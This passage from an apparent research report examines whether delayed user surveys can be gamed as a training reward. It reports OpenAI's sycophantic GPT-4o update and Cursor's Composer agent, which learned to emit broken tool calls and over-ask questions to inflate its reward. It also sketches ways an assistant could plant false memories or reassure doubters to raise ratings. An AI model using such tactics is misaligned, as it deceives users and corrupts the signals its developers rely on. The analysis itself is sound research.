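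So the participants' answers were themselves biased, perhaps deliberately. A student who says which of the assistant's replies she wants more of might similarly choose replies that correct her less. The researchers reduced the problem by using a criterion from outside the user's answers. When a participant wanted several tweets equally, the researchers favoured those without hostility towards an out-group. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

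The simulation is optimistic in ranking tweets by each user's actual answers, because a real platform would need to use predictions, which may correlate with those answers at only 0.2. It may be pessimistic in another way, because a set of twenty tweets included few civil ones from the other side. No one used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether months of optimizing for stated preferences would change those preferences.

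A newer audit found a gap between the values promoted by the feed on X (formerly Twitter) and those its users say they hold. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their personal values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' stated values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted.

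The researchers suspect that replies are partly responsible. Users mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't, perhaps because they were arguing. According to code that Twitter released in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so objecting to posts could have led the feed to show users more posts like them. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation causally, and their evidence for it comes from only 961 engagement events by 149 people. An assistant's developer has to interpret similar signals. A student who sends five more messages about a problem may be absorbed in it, or may still be waiting for a usable explanation.

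### The GPT-4o update

Thumbs ratings are less ambiguous than replies, but they misled OpenAI in April 2025, when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The company later explained how a reward based on these ratings passed its checks.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change, including the new thumbs reward, had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It has also seen the assistant's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that this happens broadly.

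Two changes can each pass a test alone but fail it together. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering reply 2 points lower than a frank one, while the thumbs reward scores it 5 points higher, or 9 if the assistant remembers what the user likes to hear.

| Change | Weight on thumbs reward | Advantage of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0% | −2 |
| Thumbs reward only | 20% | 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 5 = −0.6 |
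| Both | 20% | 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 9 = +0.2 |

Training discourages flattery when either change is made alone but encourages it when both are made, even though four fifths of the weight is still on a reward that discourages it.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on those impressions alone. It chose to launch because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

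OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had shown that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Besides flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

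OpenAI doesn't explain why user feedback first supported the launch and then helped to end it. The A/B test may have reduced the reactions of a small group to a few averages, while the full release produced many detailed complaints. Either way, staff needed something besides the average rating to recognize the problem.

The case shows that a real company's checks can favour a model the company soon considers worse. It can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also gives no figures for the A/B test and doesn't say which measures favoured the update.

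It also doesn't show that a later survey would have done better. If OpenAI had surveyed users after thirty days, the first answers would have arrived in late May, nearly four weeks after it began withdrawing the update. Some people who had enjoyed being told they were right would presumably still have been glad of it by then. OpenAI concluded that it should be willing to block a launch because of testers' impressions even when the A/B results look good.

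### A coding agent retrained every five hours

Staff reviewed OpenAI's update before its release. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding agent on users' reactions so often that much of the checking has to be automatic. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They developed the system, so the article is a vendor's report on its own product.

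The agent, Composer, edits a programmer's files and runs commands for her. In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) from users' sessions with the current version. It turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, runs tests to catch serious regressions, and releases the new version. A cycle takes about five hours, so the training data comes from a model that behaves much like the one being trained. Jackson and colleagues say that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

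The feedback is fairly immediate, and typically arrives within an hour of a suggested edit. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, Cursor reports these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

These measures rely on what programmers do with the agent's work, so they are harder to raise with flattery than a thumbs rating. But Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The measures also seem close to what the training rewards, so they can't serve as an independent check on it. They can also miss bugs that show up a month after a programmer keeps an edit.

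The article is most informative about a flaw in Composer's training. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. When it tried such a task and failed, training made similar attempts less likely, but training never made invalid calls less likely because those examples had been discarded.

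As an invented example of how this affects a score, suppose Composer gets 100 tasks and succeeds at 90% of the 60 easy ones and 30% of the 40 hard ones.

| Behaviour | Tasks counted | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every task | 100 | 54 + 12 = 66 | 66% |
| Emits broken calls on 30 hard tasks | 70 | 54 + 3 = 57 | 81% |

The score rises by 15 points even though programmers get less done. The agent has changed which cases count, not anyone's judgment. An app's survey results would improve in the same way if its unhappiest students left before the survey. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

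Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor wanted the agent to ask questions when a request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too many. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if staff hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

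Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to catch than simulated tasks do, because people who are trying to get something done are less forgiving. They are right that raising a reward that truly captures what users want leads "by definition" to a better model, but the two exploits arose because the reward didn't do that. Cursor found them partly because they left obvious traces, such as a falling rate of edits. A study assistant that gradually lowered students' expectations might leave no such trace, and the students might not object at all.

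A new version every five hours would also make a monthly survey hard to use, because a student could encounter as many as 144 versions in 30 days and her single answer would apply to all of them. Cursor expects to train on later feedback as its agents take on longer tasks. It thinks this feedback will be less frequent but clearer, since the user will be judging a finished result. The article reports no results from such training.

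### Approval of Claude when users may be misled

People who ask an assistant about their relationships or health may never find out whether it was right, whereas programmers can often tell whether code works. Ratings of Claude suggest how this affects users' approval. Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found high approval in conversations that could leave users disempowered.

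The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 classify the conversations. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level severity scale. For each kind of disempowerment, they calculated the share of ratings that were thumbs-up in conversations with moderate or severe *potential* to mislead or disempower the user, and in those with signs that this had actually happened. They compared both shares with the share across all rated conversations.

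| What the conversation might distort | Approval where there was potential | Approval where there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Judgments of value | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Below baseline |

The right-hand column is the most relevant to later surveys. Approval was well below average where users had apparently made a judgment or sent a message that didn't reflect their own values. The classifier often recognized these cases because the user expressed regret, so low ratings are expected, and they are weaker evidence than they seem that people turn against an assistant once they see what it led them to do. The researchers also detected no distorted value judgments that had actually taken hold in their separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, so the result for that category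 may rest on few cases.

Approval remained above average among users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them. In the larger sample, such users came to believe that other people were conspiring against them or had hidden feelings. Some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. Most said they still held these beliefs, and few expressed regret.

For these people, a longer wait might not lower the rating. A man who left his partner because Claude confirmed his suspicion that she was spying on him may still be grateful a month later, unless something has shown him that she wasn't. The shoppers in the RLHS experiments corrected their ratings in hindsight because the researchers told them what they had bought, but nobody does the same for a user who has misread his relationship.

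The study can't show that people approve of these conversations because of the potential harm. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Differences in topic don't seem to explain the result, since the researchers found the same pattern within each topic. But people who ask for a verdict may simply like getting one. Anthropic notes that users typically sought out these replies with questions such as "what should I do?" and seldom objected to the answers. It also cautions that users who leave ratings may not be typical.

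### What Anthropic's preference model favoured

Training directly on these thumbs ratings would probably encourage some of the replies that the researchers worry about. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model of the kind used to train Claude would also encourage them. The model was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

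The researchers needed conversations in which a disempowering reply was a real possibility. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 candidates, and the researchers kept the 360 that most often drew such replies from a smaller model told to be as validating and directive as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers had the preference model choose the best of 1, 2 and so on up to 32 replies, and checked how often its choice supported disempowerment. For comparison, they also used two artificial judges, one that chose a disempowering reply whenever one was available and one that always avoided them.

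As the preference model chose from more replies, its choices stayed about as disempowering as Sonnet's original replies. So it didn't show the strong preference for disempowering replies that the thumbs ratings had suggested. Its training for honesty and harmlessness may have offset some of what users like in the moment. But it didn't steer Claude away from such replies either, even though the researchers had chosen prompts that invited them.

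Choosing the best of 32 replies is mild optimization, and a preference too weak to notice at this level could become visible under reinforcement learning. The replies also answered invented prompts and were judged immediately, so the result doesn't show which replies a model trained to predict later endorsement would rate highest.

The classifier that judged the replies was also noisy. It sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, and sometimes to two replies with the same advice only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

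One of the researchers' examples shows how hard the label can be to interpret. A user with a report due at five o'clock is tired and hasn't eaten, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". Both replies give her the same plan, which is to eat something and then return to the report. One tells her to start. The other adds that she knows her situation better than the assistant does and asks which option sounds more doable. The preference model scored the directive reply at 0.84 and the other at −0.14. The classifier counted the directive reply as supporting disempowerment, but a hungry person with a deadline might well have good reason to be glad of it the next day.

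## Experiments on how later evaluations can be raised without more benefit

A student who has used a study assistant for a month can't judge it by a single fact, unlike the hungry user, who knows by the next morning whether she finished her report by five. To say whether she is glad she used it, the student has to remember how much statistics she knew at the start, how much time and effort she put in, and what the assistant did, and then tell someone her answer. Psychologists have found ways to change people's answers at each of these steps without benefiting them more.

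Many of these experiments predate chatbots and concern courses or hypothetical choices. In the chatbot experiments, participants gave ratings right after a conversation or took a memory test within a week. None surveyed an assistant's users weeks later about whether they were glad they had relied on it, so applying the results to a 30-day survey requires an inference.

A bias must also differ between versions of the assistant for optimization to exploit it. People often come to see outcomes more favourably on their own. Gilbert and Ebert (2002) give the example of voters who recognize a candidate's strengths after the candidate wins, despite having opposed them. If students look back a little too kindly on every version alike, all the scores rise and the A/B test still picks the same winner. The score becomes misleading when one version does more than another to make students look back kindly.

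### Remembering a worse start

A statistics student's sense of progress depends on where she thinks she began. If she rates herself 6 out of 10 today, she sees a gain of one point when she remembers starting at 5 and three points when she remembers starting at 3, although she knows the same amount of statistics in both cases.

In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, Conway and Ross (1984) had students rate their study skills before taking a study-skills course. Afterwards, the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them, while students still on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course didn't improve grades. Insight could explain some of the change, since a student who learns what good notes look like may realize that her old ones were poor. But if the students had gained much insight into studying, their grades should probably have improved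 too.

People seem to infer their past partly from what they now believe. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, cite an experiment by Ross, McFarland and Fletcher in which people who were convinced that frequent toothbrushing was harmful then remembered brushing less in the previous few weeks. In another experiment they cite, persuading people that extroversion was good or bad changed how much extroverted behaviour they remembered. These results support the mechanism but don't replicate the finding about the course.

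None of these experiments involved a chatbot, but an assistant could use the same mechanism by telling a student how far she has come since regression tables made no sense to her, when she could always read them. It might not even need to mention the past, because if it convinces her that the app works, she may remember starting out worse than she did.

### Justifying effort and past choices

People also tend to think better of something that took them effort to get, perhaps because they would otherwise have to admit the effort was wasted. In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills had some women read embarrassing sexual material aloud before joining a discussion group. These women then rated a deliberately dull discussion higher than did women who had gone through a mild initiation or none. Gerard and Mathewson found the same pattern in 1966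 with electric shocks instead of embarrassment. Both experiments were small, and participants gave their ratings in the same session.

An assistant might raise a student's later score by demanding effort that teaches nothing, such as a long setup questionnaire, and then reminding her how much work she had put in. Useful effort might also raise the score in this way. If students have to attempt each problem before they see a solution, they may give a higher score because they learned more, because they worked harder and want the work to have been worthwhile, or both.

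Making a choice can also change what people remember about their options. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, asked students to choose between two imaginary job candidates, blind dates or roommates, each with good and bad features. Later, the students saw a list of features and had to say which option each one belonged to, or whether it was new. The researchers measured how much a student's memory favoured option A with the formula

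$$(P_A + N_B) - (N_A + P_B).$$

$P_A$ is the proportion of positive features she attributed to A, $N_B$ is the proportion of negative features she attributed to B, and so on. Someone who attributes 60% of the positive features to A and 40% to B, and splits the negative ones evenly, scores 0.2. The researchers then converted the scores to standard deviations from the average and reversed the sign for students who had chosen B, so a positive average means that students' memories favoured the option they had chosen.

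| Choice | Students | Delay | All features | Positive only | Negative only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 142 | 5 minutes | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Blind dates | 75 | 45 minutes | 0.22 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Roommates, first group | 77 | 45 minutes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Roommates, second group | 172 | 5 minutes | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Roommates, rejecting one | 207 | 5 minutes | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

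Students favoured their choice mostly by crediting it with extra good features, including, in some experiments, features that neither option had. Mather and colleagues suggest that this distortion may be good for people's wellbeing because it reduces regret about the options they turned down. It would also hide some bad choices from a developer who tried to find them by asking students about regret.

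An assistant may be able to change what a student believes about a past choice. Henkel and Mather asked 80 students to make five choices and tested their memories two days later. Fifty misremembered at least one choice, and their memories favoured the option they wrongly believed they had picked. In a second experiment, the researchers waited a week and then falsely reminded some people that they had chosen an option they had rejected. Their memories then favoured that option, and the features that made it look good seemed more vivid to them.

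In *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, participants chose between pairs of faces, and the researchers sometimes showed them the face they had rejected as if they had picked it. When participants missed the switch, they later remembered rejected faces as ones they had chosen.

People can show the bias when somebody else chooses for them. Benney and Henkel (2006) assigned options to some participants and told them either that the selection was random or that it suited their personality and was in their best interest. Participants' memories favoured the assigned option only if they believed it was in their best interest. Similarly, a study assistant could easily tell a student that it had designed her plan around the way she learns, even if everyone gets the same plan. We can only guess whether students would believe a chatbot that told them this and remember the month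 more fondly as a result.

The finding about memory is fairly robust, but it applies narrowly. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) reviewed a dozen papers and found solid evidence that people shown a list of features attribute some to the wrong option in ways that favour their choice. It found much weaker evidence that people distort facts, invent features or selectively forget them in favour of their choice, or that the bias appears in other kinds of memory test. One paper that asked people to recall features without a list found no such bias.

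A 30-day survey is closer to recall without a list, because it gives the student no features to sort. The survey also measures how glad she is, whereas the experiments measured which features people remembered. Participants in the experiments had two clearly described options, but the student may never have compared the app with a particular alternative. The bias could still affect her answer, but probably by less than the scores in the table.

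### Politeness to the one who asks

A student may remember her month accurately and still give an answer kinder than her real opinion, especially if the assistant itself asks. Similarly, an interviewer who asks about his own performance usually hears a nicer answer than a third party would.

*Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether people, out of politeness, rate a computer more favorably when it asks for the rating itself. A computer showed students facts about American culture, tested them and told them how they had done, while praising its own teaching. Students then evaluated it on the same computer, on an identical one elsewhere or on paper. Those who answered on the computer that had taught them gave more positive evaluations than either of the other groups (30 participants, ten per group). The pattern was the same among another 30 people whose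 computers used a voice.

Nearly thirty years later, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the text-based experiment with 132 participants, most of them young adults, and the effect had disappeared. The paper's title, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, refers to the theory that "computers are social actors" (CASA), meaning that people automatically treat computers as they treat other people.

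| | Same computer asks | Another computer asks |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Heyselaar's replication | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The original gap was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a change in where people answer. The replication rules out an effect close to that size, but its margin of error allows one of up to about 0.3 standard deviations in either direction.

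Other attempts have also failed to support the theory. An online atlas of replication attempts lists one for *Are People Polite to Computers?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch's *Is the Social Desirability Effect in Human–Robot Interaction overestimated?* (2020). They used a robot, and their data didn't support the hypothesis. *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* reports that 25 people who tried handheld computers and a smartphone mentioned fewer likes and more dislikes when the device was present, the opposite of politeness.

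These failures may not carry over to AI assistants. Heyselaar suspects that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports a pattern that fits this explanation less well, in which adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond socially to computers but older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, still do. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should apply to chatbots because they are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer, but this is a prediction, not a test of politeness.

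How human the interviewer seems may also matter. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to engage or appease an interviewer they believed to be human than one they believed to be a computer. An assistant that chats warmly for a month and then asks, "Are you glad you relied on me?" is plausibly more likely to get a polite answer than the plain text on Nass's screens, but the experiments don't establish this. Today's students are also close in age to the group in which the politeness effect has vanished.

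The obvious precaution against polite answers is to have a third party ask, but Heyselaar notes that her participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and so been polite on both. A student who thinks the assistant will see her survey answer might also be polite.

### Planting false memories

A student could also remember help that she never received. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus has shown over decades that questions containing false details can change what witnesses remember. She told The Atlantic, in *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, that one of the most powerful techniques is to slip the falsehood into a question that seems to be about something else.

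*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a robbery. Most then answered questions, five of them misleading, from a survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot that used a language model. A control group got no misleading questions. The language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. A week later, the people who had used it still had about as many false memories.

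The chatbot's replies may explain why it misled people more than the survey did. In one exchange, a participant wrongly agreed that the robbers had come by car. The chatbot confirmed this, repeated it and explained why the detail was important. The researchers think this immediate confirmation strengthened the error.

In a second experiment, a chatbot introduced false details in ordinary conversation. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) describes how 180 people read an article. Some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, either of which could be honest or subtly misleading. The misleading summary created false memories, and the misleading chatbot created significantly more.

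Altered images, like conversation, can create false memories. In another 2025 experiment, which the MIT Media Lab summarizes, people looked at photographs and later saw either the originals again or altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited photographs had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again, and were more confident in those false recollections.

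An assistant could plant a memory of this kind by asking, "Now that we've sorted out your trouble with confidence intervals, what should we do next?" when they had hardly discussed them. If the student agrees, the assistant can praise her for how hard she worked on them. An assistant that keeps faulty notes on its users could ask this by mistake, and if the mistake made students gladder, training on the survey would reinforce it.

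These are the only results so far in this section from modern chatbots, but their subject is far from a student's own learning. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, people in the second experiment recalled the article immediately, it had no particular personal relevance to them, and they had no other source to check it against. A student can check what an assistant tells her against problem sets, grades and a month of her own experience. But a month is long enough to forget most individual sessions, and the assistant may have the only record of them.

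The researchers also set out to mislead people, using false details they had chosen in advance. The experiments therefore show how well a chatbot can plant a false memory, but not how often an ordinary assistant does so. The researchers did not test whether a false memory of useful help raises anyone's opinion of the helper.

### Agreeing with the user's verdict

The simplest way for an assistant to influence a later judgment is to discuss that judgment with the user. Suppose a student writes on day 28, two days before the survey, that she may be relying on the app too much. The assistant could comfort her by saying that she has used it exactly as a strong student would. It might help her instead by telling her that she asked for the full solution to 14 of her last 20 problems before trying them.

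*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how people respond to replies like the first. It studied quarrels between people, and participants gave all their ratings immediately. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being the person in a dispute whom most Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one side or the other over eight turns.

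The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on a seven-point scale after an approving reply than after a disapproving one. The two columns for imagined disputes come from separate experiments.

| Measure | Imagined dispute, varied tone | Imagined dispute, varied source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction of being in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
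| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller but still clear for real conflicts, about which people presumably had firmer views. Nobody knows which of these 800 people were in the right, but the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the approving chatbot made people more certain regardless of the facts of their quarrel.

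Cheng and colleagues also tested two changes that might have weakened the effect. Replacing a warm, human tone with a neutral, mechanical one made no significant difference to people's judgments of the dispute. Telling them whether a person or an AI had written the reply also made no significant difference, although they trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI. A student might therefore trust an assistant's opinion of her study habits less because it came from an AI, and still be influenced by it.

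Participants were more strongly influenced when they saw the adviser as objective, and they often described approving chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". When the student discusses her use of the assistant with it, she may trust it because it has seen every session, or distrust it because it is judging its own work. The experiments don't show which is more likely, because no participant discussed how much they relied on AI.

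There was also no neutral condition, and the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The gaps in the table may therefore reflect both approval raising ratings and disapproval lowering them. The combined gap is the relevant figure for a developer choosing between an assistant that reassures students and one that challenges them, but it doesn't show how much reassurance would raise ratings compared with leaving the subject alone.

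An assistant that simply agrees with everyone wouldn't necessarily raise an endorsement score by much, because it would also agree with students who regret their month. Suppose 100 students discuss their month with the assistant, and 60 lean towards being glad and 40 towards regret. Suppose also that without the discussion, 80% of each group would answer the way they lean.

| What the assistant does | Glad, of the 60 who lean glad | Glad, of the 40 who lean towards regret | Score |
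|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't discuss it | 48 | 8 | 56% |
| Agrees with everyone | 57 | 2 | 59% |
| Agrees with the first group, reassures the second | 57 | 20 | 77% |

Agreeing with everyone makes both groups surer of themselves and raises the score by only 3 points. The large gain comes from agreeing with praise and soothing doubts. An assistant might learn to do this, since the assistants that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users learned to treat users differently when this increased their reward. The share of doubters who change their answer is invented, and a real figure would have to come from an experiment in which assistants discuss their own usefulness.

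An assistant might also present a student's progress as a joint achievement, for example by telling her, "Look what we've achieved together." Even if it doesn't exaggerate how much she learned, the assistant can get credit for improvement she owes to her lecturer or her own work. The computer tutor that Nass and colleagues used did something similar when it told students that its facts had helped them answer correctly. But students in every group saw that praise, so the experiment can't show whether it raised their evaluations of the tutor.

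Cheng and colleagues measured people's judgments right after the chat, and the effect might fade within days. Their experiments are therefore a weak guide to the student's answer on day 30 if the assistant brings up her doubts on day 10. Bringing them up on day 29, or in the same window as the survey, would be much closer to what they tested.

### When the reminder is honest

Forbidding the assistant to talk about progress might block all of this, but it would also rule out something good teachers do all the time. Suppose a student got 8 of 20 quiz questions right on her first day and gets 13 right now. If she remembers starting at 10, seeing the old result raises the gain she perceives from 3 questions to 5. If she remembers starting at 4, it lowers the perceived gain from 9 to 5. She is better informed in both cases, even though her endorsement may rise in one and fall in the other.

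The other methods can also help the user. Reminding a student that she chose to study every evening can encourage her to continue, and telling her that her doubts are unfounded is helpful if they are. An accurate recap of the month can correct a false memory as easily as a misleading recap can create one. Praise for something she did well may justifiably raise her trust in the assistant.

An accurate reminder can still be unfair, because the assistant also decides what to mention and to whom. It could truthfully list the three topics in which a student improved and leave out the seven in which she didn't. And if seeing their old quiz results pleases students who improved and disappoints the rest, training on the 30-day answer would favour showing the results only to those who improved.

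## Who answers the survey, and who has left

An endorsement score counts only the students who answer the survey, so an assistant can also raise its score without changing anyone's memory or opinion. Suppose 1,000 students start using the study assistant. After a month, 700 have benefited and would say they are glad they used it, while 300 haven't and would say they regret it. If 30% of each group answer, the developer gets 210 glad answers and 90 regretful ones. The score is 70%, the same as if every student had answered.

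The next version helps the same number of students. But 100 of the dissatisfied ones quit before day 30, so they never see the survey, and only 15% of the 200 who stay answer it.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Benefited | 700 | 700 |
| Didn't benefit, still using the app | 300 | 200 |
| Didn't benefit, quit | 0 | 100 |
| Glad answers | 210 | 210 |
| Regretful answers | 90 | 30 |
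| Score | 70% | 87.5% |

Part of the error is survivorship bias caused by *attrition*, the loss of people before their outcomes can be measured. The rest is nonresponse bias among those who stayed. Quitting alone would have raised the score to 78%, and the lower response rate alone would have raised it to 82%.

The error depends on how much more often glad students answer than dissatisfied ones. In the new version, 30% of the glad students answered but only 30 of the 300 dissatisfied ones, or 10%, so

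$$\frac{\text{glad answers}}{\text{regretful answers}} = \frac{700}{300} \times \frac{30\%}{10\%} = 7.$$

Tripling both response rates would raise the share of all students who answered to 72% but leave the score at 87.5%. A survey that only 3% of each group answered would give the right score, apart from chance error.

### When missing answers can be ignored

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin set out the distinctions that researchers still use to decide whether missing data will bias their results. Answers are *missing completely at random* when their loss is unrelated to anything about the student or her month, as when a faulty mail server loses every tenth survey. The developer can ignore these losses because the remaining answers are a smaller but fair sample.

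Answers are confusingly called *missing at random* if, among users with the same recorded traits, whether someone responds doesn't depend on what their answer would be. Suppose 40% of 500 first-year students respond and 20% of 500 final-year students do, and that 80% of the first-years are glad but only 60% of the final-years are. The raw score is 73%, because first-years are overrepresented. Counting each final-year's answer twice corrects it to 70%.

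If unhappy students answer less often than glad students who look the same in the developer's records, the answers are *missing not at random*. Weighting doesn't help here. The new version's weighted score is still 87.5% if glad and unhappy students are alike in age, course and everything else on file. The developer also can't tell from the answers alone which of these situations applies, because checking would require the missing answers.

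Song ratings, though immediate feedback, give reason to expect the worst case. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012) reports a survey of music listeners in which 65% said their preferences affect whether they rate a song. Most tended to rate songs they loved more often than songs they felt neutral about, and somewhat more often than songs they hated. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) compares two sets of ratings from Yahoo! Music. When users chose which songs to rate, one star was the most common rating and five stars the second most common. When users rated ten songs picked at random, most ratings were low and very few were high. Evidently, the songs people hadn't chosen to rate would have received far fewer top ratings.

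### What the answers establish by themselves

Instead of guessing at the missing answers, the developer can work out the highest and lowest scores they allow. Horowitz and Manski (1995) explain that nonresponse usually makes it impossible to pin down a figure for a whole population without untestable assumptions, but that it still leaves limits on the figure. For the new version, 210 of the original 1,000 students said they were glad, 30 said they regretted it and 760 said nothing. At worst, all 760 regret it, and at best, all 760 are glad:

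$$\frac{210}{1000} = 21\%, \qquad \frac{210 + 760}{1000} = 97\%.$$

The limits for the old version are 21% and 91%. The distance between the limits always equals the share of students who didn't answer. Both ranges contain the true figure of 70%, and they overlap so much that the developer can't tell which version students prefer.

A conventional margin of error would not show this, because it allows only for chance in who was sampled. With 240 answers, it would be about 4 points either side of 87.5%. Manski (2016), in *Credible interval estimates for official statistics with survey nonresponse*, raises a similar concern about government figures. Agencies commonly publish single estimates with no measure of error, and they usually deal with nonresponse by assuming it is random after adjusting for what they know about people.

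With limits this wide, the developer can tell which version is ahead only if nearly everyone answers. Suppose 70% of respondents endorse one version and 80% endorse another. To be sure the second is ahead, whatever the students who didn't answer think, the developer would need answers from more than 91% of the students in each group.

### How many chatbot users keep answering

Researchers can get answers from most participants if they ask straight after a conversation. In the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), only 3.5% to 5.0% of the people targeted for persuasion dropped out between the start of treatment and the main measurement. Studies that follow people for weeks or months lose many more.

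Four recent studies give an idea of how many people leave. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for one day or two weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people assigned to a companion chatbot with a control group. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. *Perceived support from AI health tools and exercise adherence among university students* surveyed students three times.

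| Study | Started | Later answers | Share of starters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, end of the two weeks | 625 | 500 | 80% |
| Zhao and colleagues, two weeks after that | 625 | 442 | 71% |
| Companion chatbot trial, three weeks | 183 | 155 | 85% |
| Companion chatbot trial, four weeks after that | 183 | 133 | 73% |
| AI health tools, third survey | 684 | 438 usable | 64% |
| Zhang and colleagues, about a year | 1,182 | 439 | 37% |

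These studies measured things like loneliness and wellbeing, and none reports asking participants whether they regretted relying on an assistant. They do show how many participants remained to answer later surveys. A developer who surveys ordinary users without paying them would probably get answers from a smaller share.

Dropout can differ between groups even when researchers try to prevent it. Zhao and colleagues had the control group give up AI for one day, partly to keep dropout even. Yet 85.9% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group. Money may explain the gap, since the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the control group only $5.71. Without assumptions about the missing answers, the difference between the groups on a yes-or-no question could fall anywhere in a range 40 percentage points wide. In their main analysis, the researchers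 assumed that answers were missing at random. They got similar results when they weighted the data, but weighting relies on the same kind of assumption.

Dropout doesn't always make a product look better than it is. In the Character.AI study, people who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to return for the second survey, and so were people with higher wellbeing. Many probably left for reasons unrelated to chatbots, since 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. A developer therefore can't correct for dropout by assuming that the people who left were unhappy and lowering the score.

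Researchers often compare the people who stayed in a study with those who left, but comparing their initial answers can miss differences that develop later. In the study of AI health tools, students in the final sample had initially rated the AI's support for exercise at 4.96 on average, and the others at 4.84. Even if the two groups had been identical at the start, the tool could have disappointed one of them later.

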